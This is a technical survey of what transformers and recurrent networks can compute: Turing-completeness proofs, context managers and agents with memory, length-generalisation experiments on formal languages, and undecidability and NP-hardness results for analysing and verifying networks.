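Hongjian Jiang and colleagues proved that softmax transformers of fixed size can simulate Turing machines. Their proof uses counter machines, which are Turing-complete if their number of steps is unlimited. Counter machines are very slow, though. They can store a stack of k bits as a single number, but pushing another bit then means doubling that number, which takes up to about 2ᵏ steps because they can only count up and down by one. As Brösamle and Eckstein point out, the transformer may therefore write exponentially many tokens, and its precision has to grow in proportion to the number of Turing machine steps it simulates.

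Brösamle and Eckstein's construction keeps the precision low and lets the network grow. They avoid fine fractions by writing positions in binary, spread over many values that can only be −1, 0 or 1. The transformer finds the token that records the last write to a given square by binary search, one bit per stage. Its depth and width therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of steps.

The coarse values also make it possible to correct the error that softmax introduces. If the highest attention score exceeds the next highest by β, softmax weights over n tokens differ from those of hard or averaging attention by at most 2n/e^β in total. For a million tokens, a gap of 16 keeps this difference below 1/4, and an extra feedforward network can restore every value to −1, 0 or 1. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, the gaps shrink as the text gets longer, so the network's weights would have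 to become very large to keep the error small. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that bfloat16 is precise enough for their construction up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

They also analyse models that periodically write a summary and continue from the summary alone. In their construction, a summary records the Turing machine's state, tape contents and head position. The window then only has to grow with the space the machine uses, as in Li and Wang's proof, and the number of tokens stays proportional to the number of steps.

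To test whether this theory predicts anything about trained networks, Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to solve Sudokus by trial and error with backtracking. Six layers were enough with summaries, but without them a six-layer model trained on solutions of up to 16,384 tokens did badly on many puzzles whose solutions were well within that length. Increasing the depth to eight layers fixed the problem, while switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference. This fits better with a theory in which the network has to grow than with one in which the precision has to grow, although it is only one task. Hard Sudokus take longer than easy ones but require no more memory, and a larger model with summaries, trained on solutions of up to 4,096 tokens, solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, each of which took between one and nine million tokens.

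### One network or a series of networks

In all of these proofs, the window, the precision or the network itself grows with the input. Cui and colleagues argue in a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that most of the literature has therefore proved results about scaling families rather than fixed systems. They say their paper was prompted mainly by a 2024 blog post by Hessameddin Akhlaghpour, *Are Transformers Turing-Complete? A Good Disguise Is All You Need*.

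Cui and colleagues point out that Turing-completeness requires one machine for inputs of every length, whereas a scaling family resembles a circuit family. If a Turing machine decides a language in time T(n), then for each input length n, a circuit of size about T(n)² decides it for inputs of that length. This doesn't mean that a single circuit can do everything a Turing machine can. They think results about scaling families help show how much precision or how long a window a task needs, but don't show that any deployed model is Turing-complete.

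None of the surveyed scaling-family proofs keeps the window fixed, and only two, including Li and Wang's, keep the precision fixed. The survey includes looped transformers, which repeatedly run the same layers on their own output without writing tokens. These can also simulate Turing machines, but a longer input still needs a longer window.

A fixed system that stores nothing outside its window can't be Turing-complete, because it has only finitely many possible contexts. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 128,000 positions allow 100,000^128,000, or 10^640,000, contexts. If the output rule is deterministic, each context always leads to the same next context, so within about 10^640,000 tokens the model must either stop or repeat a context and then loop forever. Anyone with unlimited time could find out whether such a model ever stops by running it until it stopped or repeated a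 context. No method can do this for every Turing machine. Sampling with a fixed seed makes no difference in principle, because the sampler's state also has only finitely many possible values.

### Summaries, queues and external memory

Real systems often handle more text than fits in the window, so they need a component to choose which tokens the model sees at each step, which Cui and colleagues call the context manager. In their definition, a fixed system consists of a transformer, an output rule and a context manager, none of which changes with the input. They show that the same transformer can belong to very different computational classes depending on the context manager.

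In one common method, the model writes a short summary of the text in its window when the window is nearly full, and the summary replaces that text. The system then reads more of the input. Coding assistants such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI have commands that summarise in this way. The system never goes back to earlier input, and everything it retains from that input has to fit in the window. It is therefore no more powerful than a Turing machine with constant space, which is equivalent to a finite automaton. It can't check whether the two halves of an arbitrarily long text are identical, or whether an arbitrarily long sum is correct.

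This does not contradict Brösamle and Eckstein, whose models simulate Turing machines with the help of summaries. Those summaries contain the whole tape, so they get longer as the machine uses more space, and the window and the network have to grow with them. In Cui and colleagues' fixed system, the summary has a maximum length.

A different context manager keeps the text in a queue. The transformer reads the first N tokens, and the context manager adds the output at the far end and deletes the first token. The stored text never gets longer than the input, so a Turing machine can simulate the system in linear space, meaning an amount of tape proportional to the length of the input. The system can also simulate any Turing machine that runs in linear space, even if the window is only two tokens long. Dale Schuurmans and colleagues showed in 2024 that a rule that reads two symbols and adds at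 most one is enough for this, and Cui and colleagues proved that a transformer can implement any rule from two tokens to one. Such a system can recognise aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which no finite automaton or pushdown automaton can do.

In this queue, tokens outside the window come back to the front later, whereas in a sliding window the model reads the most recent text and the oldest text disappears. A sliding window of fixed length has only as much memory as the window itself, so the argument from counting contexts applies to it.

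| What the context manager does | Power of the whole system |
|---|---|
| Replaces old text with a summary of limited length | At most a finite automaton |
| Keeps a queue and adds one token per step | Turing machine with linear space |
| Keeps a queue and can add two tokens per step | Turing machine |
| Lets the model read and write an external memory | Turing machine |

The last two rows come from Schuurmans and colleagues' work, and neither result is quite a complete proof about transformers. The 2023 result on external memory relies on tests in which a real language model carried out each kind of elementary step correctly, rather than on a construction of a transformer that does so. For the queue that can grow, Cui and colleagues haven't proved that a transformer can produce every pair of tokens the rule might require, although they sketch a workaround that uses two passes per step.

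If a context manager can run Python programs, the whole system is Turing-complete no matter what the transformer does, so Cui and colleagues analyse only managers that move tokens around in simple ways. For the same reason, their result on summaries doesn't apply to a coding assistant that can also save files and run programs.

### One transformer with an unlimited window

Cui and colleagues keep the window fixed. In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026), Qiao, Yu and colleagues instead consider a single transformer that can read an input of any length and everything it has written. They prove that it isn't Turing-complete if it rounds all its numbers, including those in the positional encoding, to a fixed number of decimal places.

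The main example is evaluating arithmetic expressions. The expression 1+1+1+…+1 has a different value for every number of 1s, but two effects of rounding prevent the transformer from distinguishing very long versions of it.

Limited precision makes the positional encoding repeat. Many current models represent the distance between two tokens by an angle proportional to that distance. With two decimal places, every angle is a multiple of 0.01 radians and a full turn is 6.28, so the angles repeat every 628 positions.

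Rounding also affects the total by which attention divides to get its weights. If there are enough identical copies of a token, the total exceeds the largest number the format allows, and all the weights become zero. If the extra copies score too low to count, they add nothing to the total. In both cases, once the expression is long enough, adding another 628 copies of "+1" changes nothing the transformer computes afterwards. It writes the same tokens and gives the same answer for both expressions, which is wrong for at least one of them.

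Qiao and colleagues also prove that, for transformers with unlimited precision, changing one token of a text of length n changes the output scores by at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1)/n, where L is the number of layers. This extends the idea behind Hahn's result on PARITY to models that write intermediate steps. A single digit can change the answer to a long arithmetic expression, so no fixed transformer of this kind can prefer the right token by a fixed margin at every length. The transformers in the theorem have no layer normalization, the component Chiang and Cholak used to make their PARITY network's predictions confident.

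A related theorem drops the requirement of a fixed margin and considers networks produced by randomised training. Such a network has zero probability of computing arithmetic correctly at every length if the trained weights have a continuous probability distribution and there are few acceptable ways to write the intermediate steps. Qiao and colleagues warn that neither result carries over to finite precision, where there are only finitely many possible networks, so the theorem about rounding is the relevant one for deployed models. Qiao and colleagues also leave open whether transformers with unlimited precision are Turing-complete without these extra conditions. Brösamle and Eckstein read Jiang and colleagues' theorem as showing that at least one version of the architecture is.

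### An agent with a memory

Qiao and colleagues then prove that a fixed transformer can be part of a Turing-complete system. Their *agent* consists of two transformers with finite precision, a text memory, and four simple tools that read from the memory, write to it, check whether to stop, and extract the answer. The tools are the same whichever Turing machine the agent simulates.

The memory holds the Turing machine's tape, with the current state written into the text next to the scanned symbol. The agent repeats a cycle:

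1. One transformer determines whether the machine has halted.
2. If it has not, the reading tool finds the state in the memory and copies it out along with the symbols on either side.
3. The other transformer applies the machine's table of rules to this short extract and writes a replacement for it.
4. The writing tool puts the replacement into the memory.

A machine that runs for t steps takes at most t + 1 cycles. The transformer that applies the rules reads only a short extract, so it never has to handle the distances at which rounding causes trouble. It corresponds to the finite table in Turing's definition, while the memory acts as the tape and the tools keep track of the position. The transformer that checks for halting reads the whole memory in this construction, so the agent isn't quite a fixed system in Cui and colleagues' sense. This looks like a minor exception, because the short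 extract already contains the state.

Qiao and colleagues also tested agents against single models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operators. The single model had to answer in one response. The agent repeatedly used the same model to choose an operator, work out its result, and write that result back into the expression, until only a number was left. The agent's tools did no arithmetic. At 30 operators, the agent's accuracy was higher by 23 percentage points for Llama3.1-8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM4.5-air. On short expressions the agent was sometimes no better, or worse, because every extra call is another chance to make a mistake.

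Across all lengths, GLM4.5-air got 72.9% right on its own and 83.4% as an agent. Its mathematical errors fell from 341 to 126, but the number of answers that were cut off or in the wrong format rose from 11 to 90.

These experiments support breaking long calculations into steps, but they hardly test the theorems. An expression with 30 operators is far too short to make positional encodings repeat or to fill a window. The comparison was also uneven, because the single model could write at most 1,024 tokens, while the agent could write 512 in each call and made two calls per operator, or up to 30,720 tokens for the longest expressions. GLM4.5-air failed only 11 times by running out of tokens, so such failures explain little of the gap for that model, but a model with more tokens might have worked more carefully.

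### Whether the window is machine or memory

Li and Wang prove that transformers with fixed weights and precision are Turing-complete if the window is long enough. Qiao and colleagues prove that a single transformer with fixed precision is not Turing-complete, even if the window is unlimited. The two theorems are compatible because they treat the positional encoding differently.

Li and Wang's transformer has to pick out the token exactly s − 1 places back, where s is the length of the queue. A longer input needs a longer queue, so s has to increase and the mark of 2 in the positional encoding has to move further back. Li and Wang say this, and note that nothing else in the model has to change, but they don't count the positional encoding as part of the model's size. Qiao and colleagues use one fixed rule for the encoding and round its values, so the encoding eventually repeats and can no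 longer single out a distant token. Li and Wang's theorem is therefore about a family of transformers that differ only in s, while Qiao and colleagues' theorem is about a single transformer. Brösamle and Eckstein make a similar point about Li and Wang's more efficient construction, whose positional encoding also depends on how much space the Turing machine will use.

A good reply to the objection that such families don't count is that a Turing machine also needs more tape for longer inputs. It is still considered the same machine, because its rules define it and the tape is only its memory. If the window is also memory, then Li and Wang's transformer has fixed rules and a growing memory too, and their match between window length and space is what we would expect. Li and Wang argue that at least the window has to grow, since a transformer can't read an input that doesn't fit in it.

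This reply works best for Li and Wang's proof, although their transformer needs the right value of s before it starts. A Turing machine just moves to the next square, and no algorithm can calculate in advance how much tape every halting computation will use. Someone could restart the transformer with a larger s whenever it ran out of room, but then the restarting procedure would be part of the system. The reply is less convincing for Merrill and Sabharwal's proof, in which the arithmetic inside each layer has to become more precise. It doesn't work for Brösamle and Eckstein's, in which longer computations need more layers, because the layers are clearly part of the machine.

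If a deployed model has a maximum context window, that limit is effectively part of the machine. If the same rules would keep working with more memory, a stronger machine class can still be a useful idealisation, as it is for recurrent networks with finite precision. Proofs about expressivity can't show whether a trained transformer keeps working as its text gets longer, because that depends on the weights that training produces.

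## Training experiments: which language classes networks learn

A network trains on a finite set of examples, and infinitely many languages fit any such set. If no training string is longer than 40 symbols, a network could get them all right with a rule that works at every length or with one that fails at length 41.

Experiments on learnability mostly follow one design. Researchers pick a formal language with a known level in the Chomsky hierarchy, train a network on short strings, and test it on much longer ones. If the network gets the longer strings right (*length generalisation*), they take this as evidence that it found the general rule. An architecture's *inductive bias* is its tendency to learn some rules rather than others that fit the same examples.

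### Five architectures on fifteen tasks

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, used this design on a scale that set the terms for later work. They trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks, with training strings of 1 to 40 symbols and test strings of 41 to 500. Besides simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and transformers, they tested recurrent networks with a trainable stack or tape. The score is the percentage of output symbols a model gets right, averaged over the test lengths. They reported the best run for each architecture and counted 90% as success. This is a selection of their results:

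| Task | Level | Simple recurrent | With stack | With tape | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Regular | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52.0 | 100 |
| Reverse a string | Context-free | 62.0 | 100 | 100 | 62.3 | 60.9 |
| Arithmetic with brackets | Context-free | 41.3 | 96.1 | 95.4 | 32.5 | 59.2 |
| Duplicate a string | Context-sensitive | 50.3 | 52.8 | 100 | 52.8 | 57.6 |
| Binary addition | Context-sensitive | 50.3 | 52.7 | 100 | 54.3 | 55.5 |
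| Binary multiplication | Context-sensitive | 50.0 | 52.7 | 58.5 | 52.2 | 53.1 |
| Sort digits | Context-sensitive | 27.9 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 91.9 | 99.3 |

Guessing scores 20% on the arithmetic with brackets and on sorting, and 50% on the other tasks shown.

Simple recurrent networks solved all four regular tasks and nothing else. Networks with a stack also solved three of the four context-free tasks, and networks with a tape solved the same three, plus four of the seven context-sensitive tasks. These results are close to what the hierarchy would suggest. Some of the exceptions have explanations. Binary multiplication, for example, takes a number of steps that grows with the square of the input length, but these networks take only one step per symbol.

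Transformers don't fit the hierarchy. They failed three of the four regular tasks but could sort, which is a context-sensitive task. Sorting a string of digits only requires counting how often each digit occurs, which also explains the LSTM's success. Delétang and colleagues suspect that the positional encodings cause the failures, because positions beyond 40 have values that did not occur in training. None of the five kinds of encoding they tried fixed the problem.

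The paper also examines how the networks used their memory. When reversing a string, the stack network pushed every symbol until the input ended and then popped them one by one. In arithmetic with brackets, it pushed its running result when a bracket opened and popped it when the bracket closed. A pushdown automaton would do the same, so this behavior is better evidence of a general rule than the scores are.

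Test scores alone aren't enough to place a network in a language class. The tests use strings of at most 500 symbols, and every finite set of strings is regular, so high scores don't prove that a network has learned a non-regular language. Delétang and colleagues accept this limit. They also saw accuracy decline slightly with length on some tasks they counted as solved, because small numerical errors add up. Low scores are inconclusive too, since training may miss weights that would solve the task, such as those Chiang and Cholak wrote down for PARITY.

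### Training networks as recognisers

The Chomsky hierarchy ranks machines that accept or reject strings, but the tasks above turn one string into another. Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, object that such experiments are about a hierarchy of functions, which theorists understand less well. They instead trained networks to accept or reject strings. For example, rather than reversing 001, a network has to decide whether 001#100 shows a correct reversal.

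Butoi and colleagues used 18 languages. For each, they trained networks on 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. All the networks had five layers and about 64,000 weights. Training a recogniser also requires negative examples, which are strings outside the language. Random strings are usually too easy to reject, so they made half of the negative examples by changing a few symbols in strings from the language.

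The following scores are the best of 40 training runs. Butoi and colleagues used strings of up to 80 symbols to help decide when to stop training and which model to keep. They call this their test of "expressivity", but it measures only the networks that training found, and other weights might score higher.

| Language | Level | Transformer | Simple recurrent | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and last bits match | Regular | 100 | 100 | 100 |
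| PARITY | Regular | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| 01 repeated | Regular | 86 | 100 | 100 |
| Two bracket types, at most 3 deep | Regular | 82 | 100 | 98 |
| More 1s than 0s | Context-free | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| Correct reversal | Context-free | 87 | 95 | 95 |
| Correct copy | Context-sensitive | 86 | 95 | 95 |
| Correct binary addition | Context-sensitive | 88 | 92 | 92 |
| Correct sorting | Context-sensitive | 88 | 96 | 83 |

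No architecture scored 100% on any language except regular ones and the majority language, and the transformer's score on majority was slightly below 100% before rounding.

About half the test strings belong to the language and another quarter are random, so a network that checks only the general format already gets about three-quarters right. This makes scores around 90% less impressive than they look. On binary addition, the two recurrent architectures scored 92% and misclassified only strings in the right format with the wrong sum, so they may have learned the format without learning to add.

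Butoi and colleagues' method reproduces some of Delétang and colleagues' results. Transformers still do badly on PARITY, and recurrent networks still do best on most regular languages. But the LSTM no longer sorts almost perfectly. On the language in which the first and last bits match, the average transformer got 99%, against 60% for simple recurrent networks, whereas recurrent networks did better in the earlier study. Besides changing the task, Butoi and colleagues gave their simple recurrent networks several layers and a different activation function. The rankings therefore depend on the experimental set-up as well as the architectures.

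### Networks with a trainable stack

Stack-augmented networks are the closest thing to a learned pushdown automaton, and researchers have been building them since the early 1990s. An ordinary stack is difficult to use in training because it either pushes or pops, while training adjusts weights by small amounts and needs the output to change gradually in response.

Armand Joulin and Tomas Mikolov's 2015 solution, which Delétang and colleagues also used, was to perform every stack operation at once and take a weighted average of the results. Suppose the stack holds 5 on top of 3, the next value to push is 9, and the network gives pushing and popping a weight of ½ each. Pushing would put 9 on top and popping would leave 3 on top, so the new top is ½ × 9 + ½ × 3 = 6. The positions below it become 2.5 and 1.5 in the same way. If training drives the weights towards 0 and 1, the stack behaves like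 an ordinary one.

This stack can't handle languages that require guessing, such as palindromes with no marked middle. *Stack Attention* (DuSell and Chiang, 2023) handles them by simulating every possible run of a pushdown automaton. Each run has a weight, and the stack outputs the weighted average of the items on top when the runs end. The number of runs grows exponentially with the length of the text, but reusing shared parts of the calculation reduces the time to cubic. DuSell and Chiang prove that a transformer with this component in place of ordinary attention can recognise every context-free language.

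In training experiments on five context-free languages, these transformers consistently did better than standard ones. On a language designed to be as hard to parse as any context-free language, they also beat an earlier recurrent network with a similar stack. DuSell and Chiang tested the networks on predicting the next symbol, not on accepting or rejecting strings, so the results don't quite show that the networks learned to recognise the languages.

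The comparison with a pushdown automaton is also inexact, because an automaton has one fixed table of rules, whereas the network computes new weights for the rules at every symbol. DuSell and Chiang's component is also slow. On parallel hardware, it takes time proportional to the square of the text's length, while the time for ordinary attention grows with the logarithm of the length. The design in *A Transformer with Stack Attention* (2024) instead keeps ordinary tokens and uses attention to point to the one currently on top of the stack.

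### Shortcuts to automata

A transformer that fails on long strings may still have learned something systematic about short ones. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers to track the states of 19 finite automata over random inputs of 100 symbols. Training used at most a million sequences, a tiny fraction of those possible, so the networks couldn't have memorised the answers. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs got more than 99% right on new sequences of the same length. One of the automata tracks five objects, a task that a transformer of fixed depth probably can't do at every length.

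A network with 16 layers can't go through 100 steps one at a time. It has to use what Liu and colleagues call a *shortcut*, a solution whose depth grows more slowly than the input's length. For PARITY, a natural shortcut is to count all the 1s at once and then look up whether the count is odd. But the network has to learn the lookup from examples, and a random string of 100 bits almost always has between 35 and 65 1s, so it sees almost no examples with a count of 20 or 90.

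The networks failed much as this would predict. Their accuracy dropped when the test strings had unusually many or few 1s, even at the length used in training, and it dropped sharply on longer strings. Positional encodings are only part of the cause. When Liu and colleagues shifted the positions at random during training, so that training covered every position in the test, accuracy on longer strings improved but was still imperfect. LSTMs made no mistakes in these tests.

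Transformers also made no mistakes when they wrote down each state before computing the next and had a built-in bias toward recent tokens. They then followed the automaton step by step, which takes longer but doesn't depend on which counts appeared in training. Liu and colleagues don't claim to have established which shortcuts the networks used, although some attention patterns matched their theoretical constructions.

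### Functions that depend on every symbol

Transformers fail to learn PARITY in almost every experiment, even though weights that compute it exist. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, argue that these weights are very hard to reach by training. Training repeatedly measures the network's error, called the loss, and changes the weights slightly to reduce it. This works best when good weights are surrounded by others that are nearly as good.

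Hahn and Rofin prove that small random changes to a transformer's weights destroy its ability to compute PARITY on long strings. If a transformer computes PARITY perfectly, with 1 for even and −1 for odd, then changing all its weights by random amounts, however small, raises its average squared error to about 1 on long enough strings, the same error as always answering 0.

This again happens because flipping one input bit barely changes the numbers inside the network. Turning that small difference into the opposite answer requires very large weights or strong amplification by layer normalization, and both also magnify errors in the weights. The theorem applies to any function whose average sensitivity is as high as PARITY's. Majority has an average sensitivity of only about √n, and transformers learn it well.

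Their experiments with strings of 4 to 30 bits fit the theory. As strings got longer, networks trained on PARITY became more fragile, while those trained on three less sensitive functions hardly changed. During training on 25-bit strings, the loss suddenly fell to zero just as the fragility jumped. When the transformer wrote a running answer, each step depended on only two bits, and the fragility stayed low even at around 300 bits.

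Hahn and Rofin's theorem describes the region around good weights, not the path that training takes, so it doesn't prove that training must fail. It also doesn't establish anything definite about any particular string length. But it does explain why a solution found on short strings is likely to fail on longer ones, since training would have to find exactly the right weights.

### Which languages extend to longer strings

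Low sensitivity is not enough for length generalisation, because transformers also have trouble with some languages in which most symbols don't matter. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more precise criterion based on C-RASP, a small programming language. A C-RASP program computes a yes-or-no value or a whole number at every position in a string. It can count earlier positions with some property, add, subtract and compare counts, and combine yes-or-no values. In the version for transformers with positional encodings, it can also look back a fixed distance and use repeating patterns of positions.

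One of their examples recognises strings of a's and b's that contain "ab". On the string baaba it gives:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | b | a | a | b | a |
| Is the previous symbol an a? | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does an "ab" end here? | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Number of "ab"s so far | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The program accepts the string because the last count is at least 1.

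Similar programs can recognise aⁿbⁿcⁿ, majority, and balanced brackets of one type, but no program can recognise PARITY. A program can count the 1s, but it has no operation for telling whether a count is odd, and Huang and colleagues prove that it has no other way to get the answer. No program can recognise the strings of a's, b's and e's whose last symbol other than e is a b, either, although a finite automaton with two states can. Copying arbitrary strings is also impossible, because a program passes on only a limited number of counts from the first half of a text. These counts take up about log n bits, and an arbitrary string of n bits needs n.

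Their theorem guarantees length generalisation for every language with a C-RASP program, but the learner is idealised. For each n, it considers the transformers that are correct on all strings up to length n/2 and picks one that is close to the simplest, by a particular measure. If the language has a C-RASP program, this measure stays below some limit as n grows, which leaves only finitely many possible algorithms. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length, so only correct ones remain once n is large enough.

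Huang and colleagues tested the criterion with ordinary training on 17 regular languages. They found programs for 13 and proved that none exists for the other four. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols worked at lengths of 101 to 150 for the 13 languages and failed for the four. These results match the criterion, although the researchers helped the networks somewhat by choosing training settings based on performance on strings of up to 100 symbols. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports the same split across languages and random starting weights in a larger test, with training up to length 200 and testing up to 500.

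C-RASP is more useful here than TC0. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) points out that the tasks in such tests all lie within TC0, yet transformers extend to longer inputs on only some of them. But the theorem doesn't specify how long the training strings have to be. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) reports a later proof that no algorithm can calculate this length for C-RASP programs in general, although a finite-precision version has an exponential bound. So even when a language has a C-RASP program, there is no general way to choose a test length that would settle whether a network has learned the right rule.

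A C-RASP program for a language doesn't guarantee that transformers will learn it in practice either. The language in which 01 repeats has a simple program, which checks that the number of 0s minus the number of 1s is 0 or 1 after each symbol and 0 at the end. Yet the best transformer in Butoi and colleagues' experiments scored 86% on it. They trained their networks on a fixed set of 10,000 strings and, unlike Huang and colleagues, did not randomly shift the positional encodings. The low score looks like a failure of the training set-up rather than a limit of the architecture.

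### Language models and formal languages

In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained language models briefly on a formal language before ordinary training on web text. They call this first step *pre-pretraining*. They expected it to work best with languages that have nested structure, as natural language does, and that have a C-RASP program, so that transformers could learn them robustly.

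The most helpful language, crossing brackets of many types, such as ([)], satisfied both conditions. A billion-weight model trained on about 30 million tokens of this language needed 1.10 billion tokens in total to match one trained on 1.63 billion tokens of web text alone, a saving of 33%. In smaller models, properly nested brackets of many types also helped, even though that language has no C-RASP program. A copying language and random strings made the models worse.

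Hu and colleagues also trained models on imitations of the crossing brackets, which had the same frequencies of short sequences but didn't follow the rule. These helped less, which suggests that the rule itself matters. After training a model on web text, they removed half of its attention heads. The model did better when they kept the half that mattered most for the brackets than when they kept a random half, so it was still using some of what it had learned from the brackets. However, they saw the gain in fairly short training runs, and too much pre-pretraining made the results worse.

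Large language models are already trained on huge amounts of text, so researchers can test them on formal languages directly. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) introduces ChomskyBench, which covers every level from regular to recursively enumerable and checks the models' written working. Performance varied with the level of the hierarchy, unlike that of the small transformers in Delétang and colleagues' study, which could sort but couldn't compute PARITY. One likely reason is that models that write out their working are not limited to a single pass. Tasks at higher levels also tend to need longer working, with more chances for error, so the ranking may reflect the amount of work as much as the kind of memory required.

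## Proofs about how hard it is to answer questions about a network

However many inputs someone tests, a network may behave differently on the rest. To be certain that the network never gives a particular output, or that a shorter description always matches its behavior, someone has to reason about the weights. Computability theory rules out some programs that would do this for every network, and complexity theory suggests that others will sometimes be too slow to use.

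### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that if a question about what a program does is non-trivial, no algorithm can answer it correctly for every program. A question is non-trivial if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. This result, known as Rice's theorem, does not cover questions about what a program's code looks like.

For example, no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it ever answers "yes". For any program P, we can write a program Q that ignores its own input, runs P, and answers "yes" if P stops. Q answers "yes" exactly when P stops, so an algorithm that could tell whether any program ever answers "yes" could also tell whether any program stops. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. The proofs for other questions differ in what Q does after P stops.

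The theorem covers neural networks if they form a Turing-complete class, such as recurrent networks with rational weights and unlimited precision, or agents with an external memory. Even then, it only rules out a method that works for every network in the class. We may still be able to answer the question for a particular network. For example, we know that Euclid's method always stops, even when it's written in a Turing-complete language.

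If a fully specified network has finitely many possible inputs, every question about its outputs is decidable, because a program can run the network on every input. This is rarely practical. There are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels. A computer that checked 10¹⁸ of them a second would need 10²¹⁸ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

### Comparing recurrent networks

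Practitioners would like to answer some of the undecidable questions about recurrent language models. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) studies single-layer networks that use the activation function R, have rational weights and unlimited precision, and take one step per symbol. It proves that no algorithm can determine in general whether two such networks assign the same probabilities to all strings, or whether a smaller network could replace a given one.

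Both proofs use a network that simulates a Turing machine as the network reads a string of a's. After every symbol, the network gives probabilities for another a and for the end of the string. Its score for the end is the difference between two of its units, which is 1 at the step when the machine halts and 0 at every other step. Its score for another a is always 0. The end therefore has a probability of about 73% at the halting step, and both options have a probability of ½ at every other step.

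If the machine never halts, the network is equivalent to tossing a coin at every step, which needs no hidden units. If the machine halts, the network differs from the coin at one step. An algorithm that could tell whether the two are equivalent, or whether the hidden units are unnecessary, would therefore solve the halting problem. The result about smaller networks is the most relevant to our question, because a much smaller network with the same behaviour would be a step towards a readable procedure.

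Chen and colleagues also show that no algorithm can determine in general whether the probabilities a network assigns to all finite strings add up to 1. Training doesn't guarantee that they do. The paper describes a two-layer network that training would leave unchanged even though its probabilities add up to less than 1.

If the probabilities do add up to 1, a program can determine whether any string has a probability above, say, 0.1. It lists the strings and adds up their probabilities until it finds such a string or the total exceeds 0.9, at which point no remaining string can have a probability above 0.1. But no computable function of the network's size limits how long the most likely string can be, so the search may take extremely long.

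Researchers who want to understand a recurrent network often try to extract a finite automaton that behaves like it. One way to check the result is to determine whether the two are equivalent. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) uses the same coin-tossing argument, with a one-state automaton as the coin, to prove that no algorithm can do this in general for a network and a probabilistic automaton. It follows that no algorithm can compute the distance between them in general, whichever measure of distance is used.

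The comparison becomes decidable if it is limited to strings of at most m symbols, but it is still at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve in exponential time. This hardness result depends on measuring the size of m by its number of digits, so a limit of 1,000,000 has size seven.

Another of their theorems holds even at finite precision. Suppose the network's probabilities add up to 1, and so do the automaton's. It is then NP-hard to decide whether the two differ by more than a given amount on at least one string up to a given length, which almost certainly means that no method can do so quickly in every case. However, the network in the proof has two hidden units and ignores the symbols it reads, and all the difficulty is in the automaton. The theorem is therefore weak evidence that networks are hard to understand, because the automaton was meant to be the easier of the two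 to understand.

Marzouk and de la Higuera conclude that there is an unavoidable trade-off between a network's expressive power and its interpretability, which they measure by how hard it is to extract a finite automaton from the network. This seems too strong. Their undecidability proofs need unlimited precision, and a network with finite precision is already a finite automaton. Two deterministic automata can be compared in time that grows with the cube of their number of states. Even a small network can have 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ states, so this comparison is decidable but can be too large to carry out.

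### Verifying feedforward networks

A typical question about a feedforward network is whether any input within certain ranges leads to an output within certain ranges. For example, an engineer might ask whether a collision-avoidance network ever advises "no action" when another aircraft is close. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argue in *Reluplex* that this problem is NP-complete for networks with the activation function R.

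A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Here the proof is an input, which anyone can check by running the network. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most theorists believe no such method exists.

To show that verification is among the hardest, Katz and colleagues turn logical formulas into networks. The formula is a list of clauses such as "x or not y or z", and the problem is to find values of 0 or 1 for the variables that make every clause true. This problem, called 3-SAT, is a standard NP-complete problem. A network can compute a clause with literals q₁, q₂ and q₃ as

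1 − R(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

where "not y" is 1 − y. The result is 0 if all three literals are 0, and otherwise 1. For "x or not y or z", the formula simplifies to 1 − R(y − x − z), which is 0 only when y is 1 and the other two are 0. A final unit adds up the n clauses. Asking whether its total can reach n is the same as asking whether some assignment makes the whole formula true.

The inputs of a real network can also take values between 0 and 1, and the published proof has a gap here. Katz and colleagues add units that compute R(ε − x) + R(x − 1 + ε) for a small number ε, and require the result to lie between 0 and ε. They intend this to force x close to 0 or 1, but the result is also 0 when x = ½, so ½ is allowed. Setting every input to ½ then makes every clause equal 1, whatever the formula. A simple condition closes the gap: require R(x) − 2R(x − ½) to be 0, since it is 0 when x is 0 or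 1 and positive in between.

The same paper shows that the cases people care about can be much easier than the worst case. A unit passes its total through when it is on and outputs zero when it is off. Once we know which units are on, the rest of the problem is linear and standard methods solve it quickly, but a network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, on-off patterns. The Reluplex program considers a unit's on and off cases separately only when it has to.

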